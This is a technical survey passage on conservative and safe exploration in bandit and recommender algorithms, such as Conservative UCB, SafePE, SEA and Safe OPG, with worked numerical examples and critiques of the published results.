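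Suppose the default earns 0.5, α = 0.9, and a podcast streams in 60% of its trials. After s trials, a suitable lower bound on its streaming rate is 0.6 − √(log(s³/δ)/(2s)), with δ = 0.05. The table gives the number of default visits the platform needs to keep total reward above the required level while running the trials.

| Podcast trials | Lower bound on its rate | Default visits needed | Needed if trials count as zero |
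|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 159 | 180 |
| 50 | 0.22 | 234 | 450 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 280 | 900 |
| 150 | 0.35 | 286 | 1,350 |
| 400 | 0.44 | 96 | 3,600 |

The number of default visits needed peaks at about 287, so after that many the platform never has to return to the default. Without the lower bounds, 287 default visits would allow only 31 trials.

It takes much longer to identify an item that is only slightly worse than the default. If the podcast streams in 40% of trials, the platform needs about 1,200 trials before it can be confident that the podcast is worse. It also needs about 3,600 default visits to keep total reward above the baseline despite those trials.

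### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues' algorithm adds this budget to a standard method called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". At each visit, it does the following:

1. Compute a confidence interval for each alternative from its logged average, replacing any negative lower bound with zero.
2. Propose the action with the highest upper bound. This favours actions that have done well and actions with few trials.
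3. Calculate the budget as it would be after playing the proposed action, using the current lower bounds for all trials of the alternatives.
4. Play the proposed action if this budget is at least zero, and otherwise play the default.

If an alternative's lower bound is above r0, the algorithm can play that alternative in step 4 instead of the default. Wu and colleagues recommend this in practice, although it improves the regret by at most a constant factor.

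With probability at least 1 − δ, the constraint holds at every visit and the regret is at most of order

√(KT) + K/((1 − α)r0),

up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary UCB has the first term too. The second is the price of safety, and it disappears if the default is already the best action, because returning to it then costs nothing.

A simpler approach, which Wu and colleagues call BudgetFirst, plays only the default until the budget can cover UCB's worst possible regret over the remaining time. With four alternatives, 10,000 visits, α = 0.9 and r0 = 0.5, that regret is about √(4 × 10,000) = 200, ignoring constants and logarithms, so BudgetFirst would need 200/0.05 = 4,000 default visits before trying an alternative. Its regret can be up to 1/((1 − α)r0) times UCB's, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term to UCB's regret.

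No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm that satisfies the constraint, some set of reward rates makes the expected regret at least

max{ K/(51.5(1 − α)r0), √(KT)/7.2 },

provided that r0 isn't too close to 0 or 1. The proof requires the constraint to hold only at the end of the T visits, so a platform that drops the earlier checks can't improve on this bound. The checks can still cost a lot in a typical problem. In simulations with a default rate of 0.5 and alternatives at 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, an algorithm with only the final check had much lower regret than Conservative UCB because it could explore early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds.

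If the platform has to learn r0 instead of knowing it in advance, the constant in one term of the regret bound rises only from 6 to 7. Changing rewards are a bigger problem. Wu and colleagues also let an adversary choose the alternatives' rewards, and the safety penalty then grows with 1/((1 − α)r0)². At α = 0.9 and r0 = 0.5, that factor is 400, compared with 20 without the square. They don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

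### Rewards that depend on features

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to the linear reward model, in which the features of the available actions can change with each visitor. Its algorithm, CLUCB, keeps an ellipsoid of plausible weights θ. It plays the action that looks best under the most favourable weights in the ellipsoid, but only if the running total would satisfy the constraint under the least favourable ones.

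They prove that CLUCB returns to the default only a limited number of times, however long it runs. Up to logarithmic factors, the limit is

d²/[(1 − α)rmin (Δmin + (1 − α)rmin)],

where rmin is the baseline's lowest expected reward in any round and Δmin is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. (The theorem as printed leaves out the first factor in the denominator, although the proof produces it.) If the baseline is sometimes optimal, Δmin is zero and the limit grows with 1/(1 − α)². For strict safety levels, this can be a weaker guarantee than Wu and colleagues', even though it doesn't grow with T.

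CLUCB can also be slow to start exploring because its first set of plausible weights is a ball around zero, which includes weights that imply negative rewards. Suppose the default earns 0.5, α = 0.9, and the ball allows a reward as low as −1. The first trial then needs 29 default visits, compared with nine if the lower bound were zero. Replacing negative lower bounds with zero, as Wu and colleagues do, would avoid the extra visits.

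The simulations used 100 actions and four features, with the tenth-best action as the baseline. Ordinary linear UCB violated the constraint in a significant share of the first 1,000 rounds, while CLUCB never did. CLUCB's regret per round stayed flat while it built up a budget, then approached linear UCB's.

Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025), in *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, allow non-linear reward models such as neural networks. Reliable confidence sets are hard to construct for these models, so their algorithm, C-SquareCB, explores at random according to the predictions. If ŷ(a) is the predicted cost of action a, every action except the one with the lowest prediction gets probability

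1/[K + γ(ŷ(a) − ŷmin)],

and the lowest-cost action gets the rest. With predicted costs of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 and γ = 20, the probabilities are 0.75, 0.14 and 0.11. The algorithm raises γ as it gathers data, which moves traffic towards the best prediction.

C-SquareCB plays the sampled action only if the predicted total cost plus a safety margin is within the limit. With a neural network, its regret is of order √(KT log T) + K log T/ε, where ε is the permitted increase in cost. Deb and colleagues also present a second algorithm, whose regret depends on the best policy's total cost instead of T. They report that both algorithms outperform earlier conservative algorithms on real data.

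The safety margin is large, though. With ε = 0.1, a baseline cost of 0.7 and δ = 0.05, the formula would require about 530 default visits between the first and second exploratory visits.

Stating the constraint in costs instead of rewards also changes how much reward can be lost. If cost is 1 minus the streaming rate, a baseline rate of 0.3 is a cost of 0.7. A 10% increase allows a cost of 0.77, or a streaming rate of 0.23, which is a 23% loss of reward. For a baseline rate of 0.02, the limit is 1.08, which is above the maximum cost of 1, so the constraint allows all the reward to be lost. A platform with low click rates should therefore state the constraint in rewards.

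### Learning from comparisons

Some systems show two options and record only which one the user prefers. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) defines an item's score as its probability of beating the best available item. It requires the total score of the better item in each pair to stay above a fraction of the baseline's total.

Comparisons show only differences between items, so a platform may never learn how good its items are in absolute terms. CLUCB's safety test can then keep sending the algorithm back to the baseline, and its regret can grow in proportion to T. The new algorithms instead measure how far each pair could be from the best item.

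The way the algorithms return to the default must also change, because comparing the baseline with itself is a fair coin toss that gives no information. When the budget runs out, the algorithms pair the baseline with another item to learn about that item. This satisfies the constraint however bad the other item is, because only the better of the two counts.

In simulations with linear utilities and a safety level of 0.95, an unconstrained algorithm's average score ratio fell to 0.839 and stayed below 0.95 for about 100 rounds. The conservative version's average ratio never fell below 0.991, but its regret was 39% higher. Always choosing the baseline gave 3.5 times the conservative version's regret. The ratios are averages over 50 runs, which can hide violations in single runs. The algorithms also used tuned settings that the safety proofs don't cover.

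### What a running total permits

A cumulative constraint lets an algorithm build up an allowance for losses and use it all at once. At α = 0.9, it can show the default item on 9,000 visits and then an item that earns no reward on the next 1,000. A fixed logging policy that satisfies the constraint would spread the same loss over all 10,000 visits.

Stage-wise constraints prevent this because they apply to each round separately. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses one for several related learning problems, and *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) uses one for a network of agents that choose a common action. In the network version, the constraint applies to the average reward over all agents, so one agent's reward can still fall far below the baseline in every round.

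*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) limits costs to a fixed budget instead of comparing them with a baseline. It bounds the sum of the violations alone, so rounds without violations can't offset rounds with them. According to the paper, methods with no violations in any round need a known safe action and a linear cost model.

All these constraints concern expected reward. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) instead constrains the reward the learner actually receives, which is closer to what a firm short of cash needs. But no algorithm can guarantee that this constraint holds if the default's rewards are random. For example, a default with a streaming rate of 0.3 has about a 22% chance of producing fewer than 27 streams in 100 visits, which would be less than 90% of the expected 30. The paper avoids this problem by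 assuming that the default's reward is a known constant.

### Safe Phased-Elimination

Conservative UCB may change its choice at every visit. Zhu and Kveton reduce the number of changes with an algorithm called Safe Phased-Elimination, or SafePE, which repeats their fixed design in phases of increasing length. In phase h, the target precision is εh = 2^(−h), and the algorithm takes three steps:

1. It computes the safest informative design for the remaining items. This is the policy that minimises the largest 1/π(a) over the alternatives still in play, while its expected reward is at least αr0 for all rates inside the last phase's confidence intervals.
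2. It plays the default for its share of the phase, and then each alternative in turn. The number of visits for each action is ½π(a)g εh^(−2) log(KT⁴/δ), where g is the minimised value from the first step.
3. It drops every alternative whose average in this phase is at least 2εh below the highest average. It never drops the default.

Suppose the default is the audiobook, with a known rate of 0.3, and the alternatives are a podcast at 0.5 and a playlist at 0.2. Let α = 0.8, T = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, and suppose every logged average equals the true rate.

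| Phase | Audiobook visits | Podcast visits | Playlist visits | Podcast's lower bound afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 943 | 118 | 118 | 0 |
| 2 | 3,773 | 472 | 472 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 10,487 | 1,886 | 1,886 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0 | 7,546 | 0 | 0.41 |

In the first two phases, the platform has no useful lower bounds, so the audiobook gets 80% of visits. In phase 3, the podcast's lower bound of 0.15 counts toward the required 0.24, so the audiobook's share falls to 74%. After that phase, the playlist's average is more than 0.25 below the podcast's, so the algorithm drops the playlist. The podcast's lower bound is now above 0.24, so the design no longer needs the audiobook.

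Ordinary phased elimination doesn't carry intervals over from one phase to the next. With a safety constraint, it would have to keep playing the default in 80% of visits, even after finding a better item.

Zhu and Kveton prove that SafePE satisfies the cumulative constraint with probability at least 1 − δ and has regret of order

√(KT) log(KT/δ) + K log(KT/δ)/((1 − α)r0).

The first term comes from finding the best of K actions, and it would be present even without a safety constraint. The second comes from the default visits needed to build up the budget for exploration. It is large when α is close to 1 or r0 is small, because each default visit then adds little to the budget. The whole bound matches Wu and colleagues' lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

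Setting the two terms equal gives T = K/((1 − α)r0)², which is roughly the number of visits before the reward lost to learning exceeds the reward lost to the safety constraint. With ten alternatives, α = 0.9 and r0 = 0.5, this is 4,000 visits. Raising α to 0.99 increases it to 400,000, while keeping α at 0.9 and lowering r0 to 0.02 increases it to 2.5 million.

The number of policy updates is of order K log T, because there are at most log2(2T) phases and at most K + 1 changes of action in each. With a million visits and ten alternatives, that is about 21 phases and at most about 230 changes, whereas Conservative UCB could make up to a million.

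Playing the default first keeps the running total safe as long as the default's extra reward covers any shortfall from exploration. But in a later design, a good alternative may also have to make up for a weak one. If the podcast earns at least 0.4 and the playlist at least 0.1, an equal split averages at least 0.25, which is safe at a required level of 0.24, but starting with a long run of playlists might not be. The platform can avoid this by playing all the actions, including the default, in descending order of their lower bounds.

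Long runs of one item also make it hard to separate the item's appeal from the effect of the time of day. Drawing actions at random from the phase's design would prevent that and require only one update per phase. The design would still guarantee an expected reward of at least αr0 on every visit, but the number of times each item appears would vary by chance.

SafePE requires r0 to be known. Zhu and Kveton leave the case of an unknown r0 to future work, but Wu and colleagues' result suggests that not knowing r0 wouldn't add much regret. SafePE also hasn't been tested experimentally yet, because Zhu and Kveton's experiments all use the fixed linear design.

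### A fixed log or an adaptive one

The same three items give a rough comparison after 100,000 visits, again assuming that logged averages equal true rates.

| Method | Streams | Playlist showings | Standard error of the playlist's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed log throughout (80% audiobook) | 31,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 |
| Fixed log for 20,155 visits, then only podcasts | 46,200 | 2,016 | 0.009 |
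| SafePE | 46,200 | 2,476 | 0.008 |
| Conservative UCB | 49,900 | about 90 | 0.04 |

SafePE earns about 50% more than a fixed log that never ends. But a fixed log that stops after the same number of visits as SafePE's first three phases does just as well. SafePE's advantage here is that the platform doesn't have to choose the stopping time in advance. If the podcast's true rate were 0.32, SafePE would continue exploring after 20,155 visits, because that wouldn't be enough data to establish that the podcast beats the audiobook.

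Conservative UCB earns the most reward because it stops showing the playlist after far fewer visits. Some of the difference comes from its confidence intervals, which are narrower than SafePE's. But 90 showings leave the playlist's rate uncertain by about 0.08 in either direction, and a platform that later wants to know whether the playlist suits some group of users would have almost no data to use.

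The logs also differ in how easily analysts can correct for bias. Conservative UCB chooses its action deterministically at each visit, so every logging probability is 0 or 1 and analysts can't use IPS to reweight the data. C-SquareCB draws its actions at random, so the platform can record usable probabilities if it accounts for the visits on which the safety test substitutes the default.

Before each phase starts, SafePE fixes how many times it will show each item, so the average for any item that enters the phase is unbiased within that phase. But pooling the phases brings back the usual downward bias of adaptive logs.

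The more adaptive methods also take more engineering work. A fixed logging policy needs no updates while it runs, SafePE needs a few per phase, and Conservative UCB needs current data at every visit. SafePE's schedule would probably not be a burden for a firm that already retrains its models daily.

### The trade between regret and later inference

A short calculation shows why low regret and precise estimates conflict. Suppose the playlist's rate is D below the best item's and individual rewards have variance σ². Estimating the playlist's rate with a standard error of e takes σ²/e² showings, and each showing loses D on average. The regret is therefore at least

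Dσ²/e².

Halving the standard error quadruples the regret. With D = 0.3 and σ² = 0.16, these are the results over a million visits if the rest of the traffic sees the podcast:

| How often the platform shows the playlist | Showings | Streams lost | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Conservative UCB would | about 90 | about 30 | 0.04 |
| With probability 1/√t at visit t | 2,000 | 600 | 0.009 |
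| In 10% of visits | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.0013 |

No row is better than another on both measures, so the choice depends on how much the platform values the estimate. The number of times UCB shows a poor item grows only with log T, so going from 10,000 visits to a million reduces the standard error by only about a fifth, while a fixed log reduces it tenfold.

According to *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), Simchi-Levi and Wang characterised the worst-case trade-off between regret and estimation error more generally, along with which designs are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other design improves one without worsening the other. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) studies the trade-off when one user's treatment affects another user's outcome. Clinical trial designers face the same choice between giving more patients the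 better treatment and keeping enough statistical power to compare treatments.

Researchers disagree about whether adaptive collection is the right starting point. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) compares simple adaptive rules with fixed designs to examine whether adapting is worthwhile for someone who cares about inference alone or about both inference and regret. *Valid Post-Contextual Bandit Inference* (2025) cites work by Fan and Glynn and by Simchi-Levi and colleagues showing that algorithms tuned for low expected regret can occasionally have very large regret.

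The conflict is much weaker for some questions. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) considers tests of whether rewards exceed a given threshold, and finds that almost unrestricted adaptive sampling still allows precise inference. To show that some item is streamed more often than the audiobook's known rate of 0.3, a platform needs data on a good item, and an adaptive algorithm sends its traffic to good items. Showing that the podcast is the best item is harder because it also requires enough data on the other items.

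## Repeated deployment and actions the baseline has never taken

Most platforms learn a policy, deploy it, and use the resulting data to learn the next one, so each learned policy becomes the next logging policy. The catalogue also changes. A music service adds songs every week, and a production policy that predates those songs gives them probability zero.

A candidate policy's IPS estimate includes no reward from songs that are missing from the log. If a candidate shows one new song in 20% of visits and otherwise follows the production policy π0, its estimate converges to 80% of π0's value, whether the song is a hit or a failure. If the platform deploys only policies that it can prove from the log are at least as good as π0, it will reject this candidate and won't collect the data that could change the result.

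### How much traffic a new item can safely have

Suppose π0 earns 0.10 per visit and the safety level is α = 0.95, so the logging policy must earn at least 0.095. The platform shows a new item in a share p of visits and follows π0 in the rest. If the item earns at least u per showing, the policy earns at least 0.10(1 − p) + up, which is safe as long as

p ≤ (1 − α)V(π0)/(V(π0) − u) = 0.005/(0.10 − u).

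If the item's reward could be zero, the item can receive 5% of the traffic. If the platform knows that the reward is at least 0.06, the share rises to 0.005/0.04 = 12.5%. With a lower bound of u = 0.095, the item could receive all the traffic.

The 5% share requires no data about the item, because the floors always leave that probability free. The first deployment can then provide the data for the lower bound. If users stream the item in 8% of its showings, about 500 showings give a one-sided 95% lower bound of 0.06. At 5% of traffic, that takes 10,000 visits. If 20 new items divide the 5% equally, showing each one 500 times takes 200,000 visits.

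### Deploying a policy once the log proves it better

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, automated the cycle of learning and deployment for search rankings and text classification. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm, or SEA, starts with the production policy deployed. At each visit, it takes four steps:

1. It records the context, action, reward and logging probability.
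2. It adjusts a new policy to increase that policy's IPS estimate.
3. It computes a lower confidence bound on the new policy's value and an upper confidence bound on the deployed policy's value.
4. It deploys the new policy if the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound.

The confidence bounds come from a version of Bernstein's inequality that uses the variance measured in the log. After t visits, the margin on each side of the estimate is

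7b log(2/δ)/(3(t − 1)) + √(2s² log(2/δ)/t),

where s² is the sample variance of the weighted rewards and b is the largest reward divided by the smallest logging probability.

In the three-item example with π0 = (0.1, 0.3, 0.6), always showing the podcast would raise the value from 0.29 to 0.50. With δ = 0.05, and if the estimates and variances match their true values, SEA switches after about 2,500 visits. If the improvement were a tenth as large and the variances were the same, it would need about 130,000. SEA doesn't use any permitted loss to switch sooner, because it is designed never to do worse than the baseline.

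Jagerman and colleagues prove that the probability of deploying a worse policy at any given time is at most 2δ, or 10% in their experiments. This bound applies to each check separately, but SEA makes a check at every visit. The proof also assumes that the new policy is independent of the log, but SEA trains and evaluates the policy on the same data, which tends to make it look better than it is. In practice, they never observed a worse deployment.

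The experiments used simulated user feedback and deliberately weak baselines, trained on 1% of the training data for classification and 0.1% for ranking. The table gives ranking quality, measured by nDCG@10, after ten million rounds on two public search datasets. nDCG@10 is higher when the most relevant documents are near the top of the first ten results.

| Dataset and clicks | Learning only from the baseline's log | SEA | Online learning without a safety rule |
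|---|---|---|---|
| MSLR-WEB10K, accurate clicks | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| MSLR-WEB10K, nearly random clicks | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Istella-s, accurate clicks | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Istella-s, nearly random clicks | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

In the two rows with nearly random clicks, SEA kept the baseline, which avoided a loss on Istella-s but missed a large improvement on MSLR-WEB10K.

A version that compared the plain estimates, without confidence bounds, was as safe in these experiments and often learned faster. With accurate feedback on a set of newsgroup posts, its total reward over a million rounds was about 564,000 higher than the baseline's, compared with 540,000 higher for SEA. Jagerman and colleagues say this version resembles normal industry practice, where firms deploy a policy after it does well on held-out data.

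The SEA paper also acknowledges that SEA can't guarantee exploration beyond the actions of the first deployed policy. If that policy gives a new item zero probability, neither version has data on the item to compare.

### Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient

Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, design a learning method for catalogues with new items. The usual approach predicts rewards for new items from features such as genre, then trains a policy to maximise the predicted rewards. If the model overestimates the rewards for some new items, the policy learns to recommend them more often.

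Their method, Safe Off-Policy Policy Gradient (Safe OPG), still trains on predicted rewards but uses the log to check safety without a reward model. It divides the production log into two folds, D1 and D2, and solves

maximise V̂(π; D1) subject to V̂₋(π; D2) > C.

V̂ is the policy's predicted value, V̂₋ is a lower confidence bound based on IPS, and C is the required value, set to 95% of the baseline's average logged reward. In the experiments, the objective also includes a bonus for spreading probability over more actions.

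The lower bound has the same form as SEA's but caps each IPS weight at τ. Because rewards can't be negative, capping the weights can only lower the estimate, and it also reduces the margin that large weights would require. The method chooses τ using a twentieth of the data and computes the bound on the rest.

Since new items don't appear in D2, the bound assumes they earn zero every time they are shown. In the earlier example, a policy that otherwise follows π0 could therefore show them in at most 5% of visits, even with unlimited data. With 250,000 visits in D2 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.0017, which lowers the limit to 3.3%. With fewer than about 30,000 visits, the margin is more than 0.005 and even π0 fails the test. A plain 95% mixture doesn't need to pass this test because it is safe by construction.

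Safe OPG can show new items more often than the mixture can if it also finds a better way to choose among existing items. For example, if it raises the existing items' average reward from 0.10 to 0.12, new items can receive up to 1 − 0.095/0.12 = 21% of visits, before subtracting the sampling margin, even if they earn nothing.

### Choosing the strength of the regularisation

To satisfy the constraint during training, Safe OPG adds a term to the objective:

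V̂(π; D1) + λR(π; D1).

R is the average of r log π(a | x) over the rows of D1. It rises when the policy gives more probability to logged actions that earned rewards, so a larger λ keeps the policy closer to what worked under π0. New items can't contribute to R.

λ starts at zero. After each update of the policy, the method checks the lower bound on D2 and sets

λ ← max{λ − η(V̂₋(π; D2) − C), 0},

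where η is a step size. If the bound is below C, λ rises and the next update is more cautious. If the bound is above C, λ falls. In the experiments, η was 0.01 and training took 10,000 steps, so a constant shortfall of 0.005 would raise λ to 0.5 by the end.

Kiyohara and colleagues use two folds because the confidence bound is valid only if the policy is independent of the data in D2. But λ changes thousands of times, and each change passes information from D2 into the policy. The platform could restore the independence by using a third fold only once, for a final check. Their convergence proof also assumes that a high enough value of R on D1 ensures safety on D2, which is much of what a platform would want the proof to establish.

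### Spending the safety margin over several deployments

Safe OPG's first policy may earn more than C. Kiyohara and colleagues' second method, DEPSUE, lets later policies spend the surplus on new items. For the k-th deployment, it requires

V̂₋(πk; Dk−1) + V̂on(π1) + … + V̂on(πk−1) > kC,

where V̂on(πj) is the average reward during deployment j, and the lower bound uses the second fold of the most recent log. This resembles the running budget in conservative bandits, but the platform updates the policy only a few times.

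To continue the earlier example, suppose the first deployment lasts 10,000 visits and shows the new item on 5% of them, earning 0.08 per showing. The average reward is 0.099, or 0.004 more than required. A second deployment of the same length then needs to average only 0.091.

| What the platform uses in the second deployment | Largest share for the new item |
|---|---|
| Neither the surplus nor a lower bound on the item's reward | 5% |
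| The surplus only | 9% |
| A lower bound of 0.06 only | 12.5% |
| Both | 22.5% |

The first deployment therefore builds up a surplus. It also gives the new item a positive logging probability, so the next IPS estimate can include the item's rewards. The drawback is that visitors in the second deployment may get less than 95% of the baseline's reward.

DEPSUE adds up the observed averages of past deployments without subtracting a margin for chance. In the example, the average over 10,000 visits has a standard error of 0.003, and the surplus is only 0.004. A platform with short deployments could therefore explore more because of a surplus that arose by chance. Subtracting a confidence margin from the surplus would prevent this but slow exploration.

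### The test with new movies

Kiyohara and colleagues tested both methods on rewards simulated from MovieLens, a public set of about a million movie ratings. They chose 800 existing movies and 200 new ones and generated 500,000 logged visits. Their baselines earned between 65% and 94% of the best possible reward. When they tested several deployments, they divided the same total number of visits among the deployments.

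The table gives the learned policy's average value relative to the baseline's, with the number of unsafe policies out of 30 in brackets. The first two methods rely on a reward model, and the second lowers the model's predictions for uncertain actions.

| Baseline's share of the best possible reward | Reward model | Cautious reward model | Safe OPG (one deployment) | DEPSUE (five deployments) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
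| 65% | 1.42 (0) | 0.99 (1) | 1.04 (0) | 1.25 (0) |
| 76% | 1.16 (0) | 0.94 (19) | 1.07 (0) | 1.10 (0) |
| 82% | 1.02 (2) | 1.01 (6) | 1.01 (0) | 1.02 (0) |
| 91% | 0.86 (30) | 1.02 (1) | 0.98 (0) | 0.98 (3) |

The ordinary model did well when the baseline was poor but was unsafe when the baseline was good. It predicted that new movies would earn as much as the ones in the log, which was too high when the baseline already chose popular movies. The cautious model was overconfident about existing movies, which did most harm when the baseline chose them badly.

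A final check with standard off-policy estimates wouldn't have solved this. In a separate test with 50,000 validation visits, the direct method approved every policy that was worse than the baseline. IPS approved 10% of the worse policies from the ordinary model and 32% of those from the cautious one, but it rejected 78% and 42% of the better policies, respectively. A combination of the two estimators still approved 72% of the worse policies from the ordinary model and 47% of those from the cautious one.

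More deployments helped most when the baseline was poor. With the worst baseline, none of the 30 Safe OPG policies showed new movies more than a tenth of the time, while 15 of the 30 policies from five deployments did. When the baseline earned 91% of the best reward, only one of the five-deployment policies did.

According to the paper's main text, DEPSUE always satisfied the constraint, but the appendix lists five of the 210 policies from five deployments as unsafe. The lowest earned 93.6% of the baseline. The appendix counts a policy as unsafe if it earns less than 95% of the baseline, whereas DEPSUE's constraint applies to the total over all deployments, so a later policy can earn less than 95% without violating it.

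### The comparison with a simple mixture

The second experiment used Wiki10-31K, a collection of about 20,000 documents with subject labels. The actions were 8,000 existing labels and 2,000 new ones. A correct label earned a reward with probability 0.8 and any other label with probability 0.2. Kiyohara and colleagues also included a simple mixture policy that followed π0 in 95% of visits and chose a new label uniformly at random in the other 5%.

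Each cell gives the policy's relative value, followed by the share of visits in which it chose a new label.

| Method | Poor baseline | Medium baseline | Near-optimal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mixture | 0.992, 5.0% | 0.984, 5.0% | 0.978, 5.0% |
| Safe OPG (one deployment) | 1.094, 9.1% | 1.099, 3.2% | 1.038, 1.1% |
| DEPSUE, two deployments | 1.057, 10.0% | 1.087, 3.6% | 1.030, 1.1% |
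| DEPSUE, five deployments | 1.032, 10.8% | 1.010, 6.7% | 0.968, 2.4% |

Both reward-model methods were unsafe in every run. With the poor and medium baselines, five deployments earned more and explored more than the simple mixture. With the near-optimal baseline, the mixture earned more than five deployments did and chose new labels twice as often. It was also always safe, while two of the 30 policies from five deployments fell below the threshold.

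The mixture could also have explored more after its first deployment. Its relative values imply that randomly chosen new labels earned about 84%, 68% and 56% as much as the three baselines. If the platform had learned these averages precisely, it could have given new labels about 31%, 16% and 11% of visits and still earned 95% of each baseline's reward. DEPSUE explored much less than this, but with the poor and medium baselines, exploring this much would mean giving up the extra reward from better choices among existing labels.

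Giving new items a large share of visits doesn't guarantee much data about each one. If 5% of 100,000 visits go to 2,000 new items, each is shown an average of 2.5 times. Kiyohara and colleagues' novelty measure counts all these showings together, so a policy could score well by repeatedly showing the same few items. A platform that wants to learn about every new item should also set a minimum number of showings for each.

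### How repeated updates affect the rate of learning

Haddouche and Sakhi's algorithms, which retrain on all the data so far, outperformed a method that learned only from the latest batch. DEPSUE also uses only the latest log for each new policy, so pooling its logs might improve it.

With several deployments, the bound for their first algorithm uses the average of S over all the logging policies, where S is smaller for a policy that takes the best actions more often. In the three-item example, S is 1.92 under water-filling at α = 0.8. If the next deployment shows the podcast in 90% of visits, S is 0.56 for that deployment and the average falls to 1.24.

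Better logging policies therefore reduce the constant in the bound, but the loss still shrinks as 1/√N over N visits, as with a single log. S never reaches zero in this example, because it is still 0.5 when the platform always shows the podcast.

The second algorithm changes the estimator so that it compares a candidate with the policies that collected the data. The corresponding uncertainty term disappears as those policies approach the best one. After k deployments of m visits each, the loss is at most of order

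1/(√m · k^c)

for any chosen c below 1, compared with 1/(√m · k^0.5) for the first algorithm. With c = 0.9, a hundred deployments reduce the bound by a factor of 63 instead of 10, ignoring constants. The proof requires the best action to be clearly better than the second best in at least some contexts.

A platform can't use the bound to decide how often to update, because its constants are too large. Suppose the best action earns 0.6 more than any other and every policy takes it with probability at least 0.01. Even with an ideal starting policy, the 95% bound at c = 0.9 stays above 1 for about the first 33,000 deployments of 10,000 visits each.

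The experiments give a better idea of the benefit. In one test, Haddouche and Sakhi used 100 image classes and three starting policies, and kept the total number of interactions fixed. These are the rewards for the second algorithm:

| Starting policy | Before learning | One deployment | Ten deployments | 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.077 |
| Good but still varied | 0.268 | 0.440 | 0.555 | 0.621 |
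| Strongly favours its top choices | 0.531 | 0.572 | 0.614 | 0.649 |

Going from one deployment to 100 improved the varied policy's result most. That policy was good enough to produce many rewarded examples but still had much room to improve. The uniform policy improved sevenfold but was still poor, because it started with few rewarded examples.

### The coverage assumption

Both convergence rates require every policy the algorithm might deploy to take the best action in each context with at least some fixed positive probability. This is weaker than the condition in earlier work, which required a minimum probability for every action, because it lets a policy give bad actions zero probability.

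However, a platform doesn't know in advance which actions are best. The simplest way to guarantee the condition is to give every action a minimum probability, which is the stronger requirement again. Water-filling gives each existing item a logging probability of at least 1/g. It also gives new items a minimum probability if the platform includes them in the design with a production probability of zero.

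If the platform leaves new items out, the assumption fails wherever one of them is the best choice. Reserving 5% of visits for 100 new items, chosen uniformly, gives each a probability of 0.0005 and satisfies the assumption for them. But the constant in the faster rate is then about 20 times larger than with a minimum probability of 0.01.
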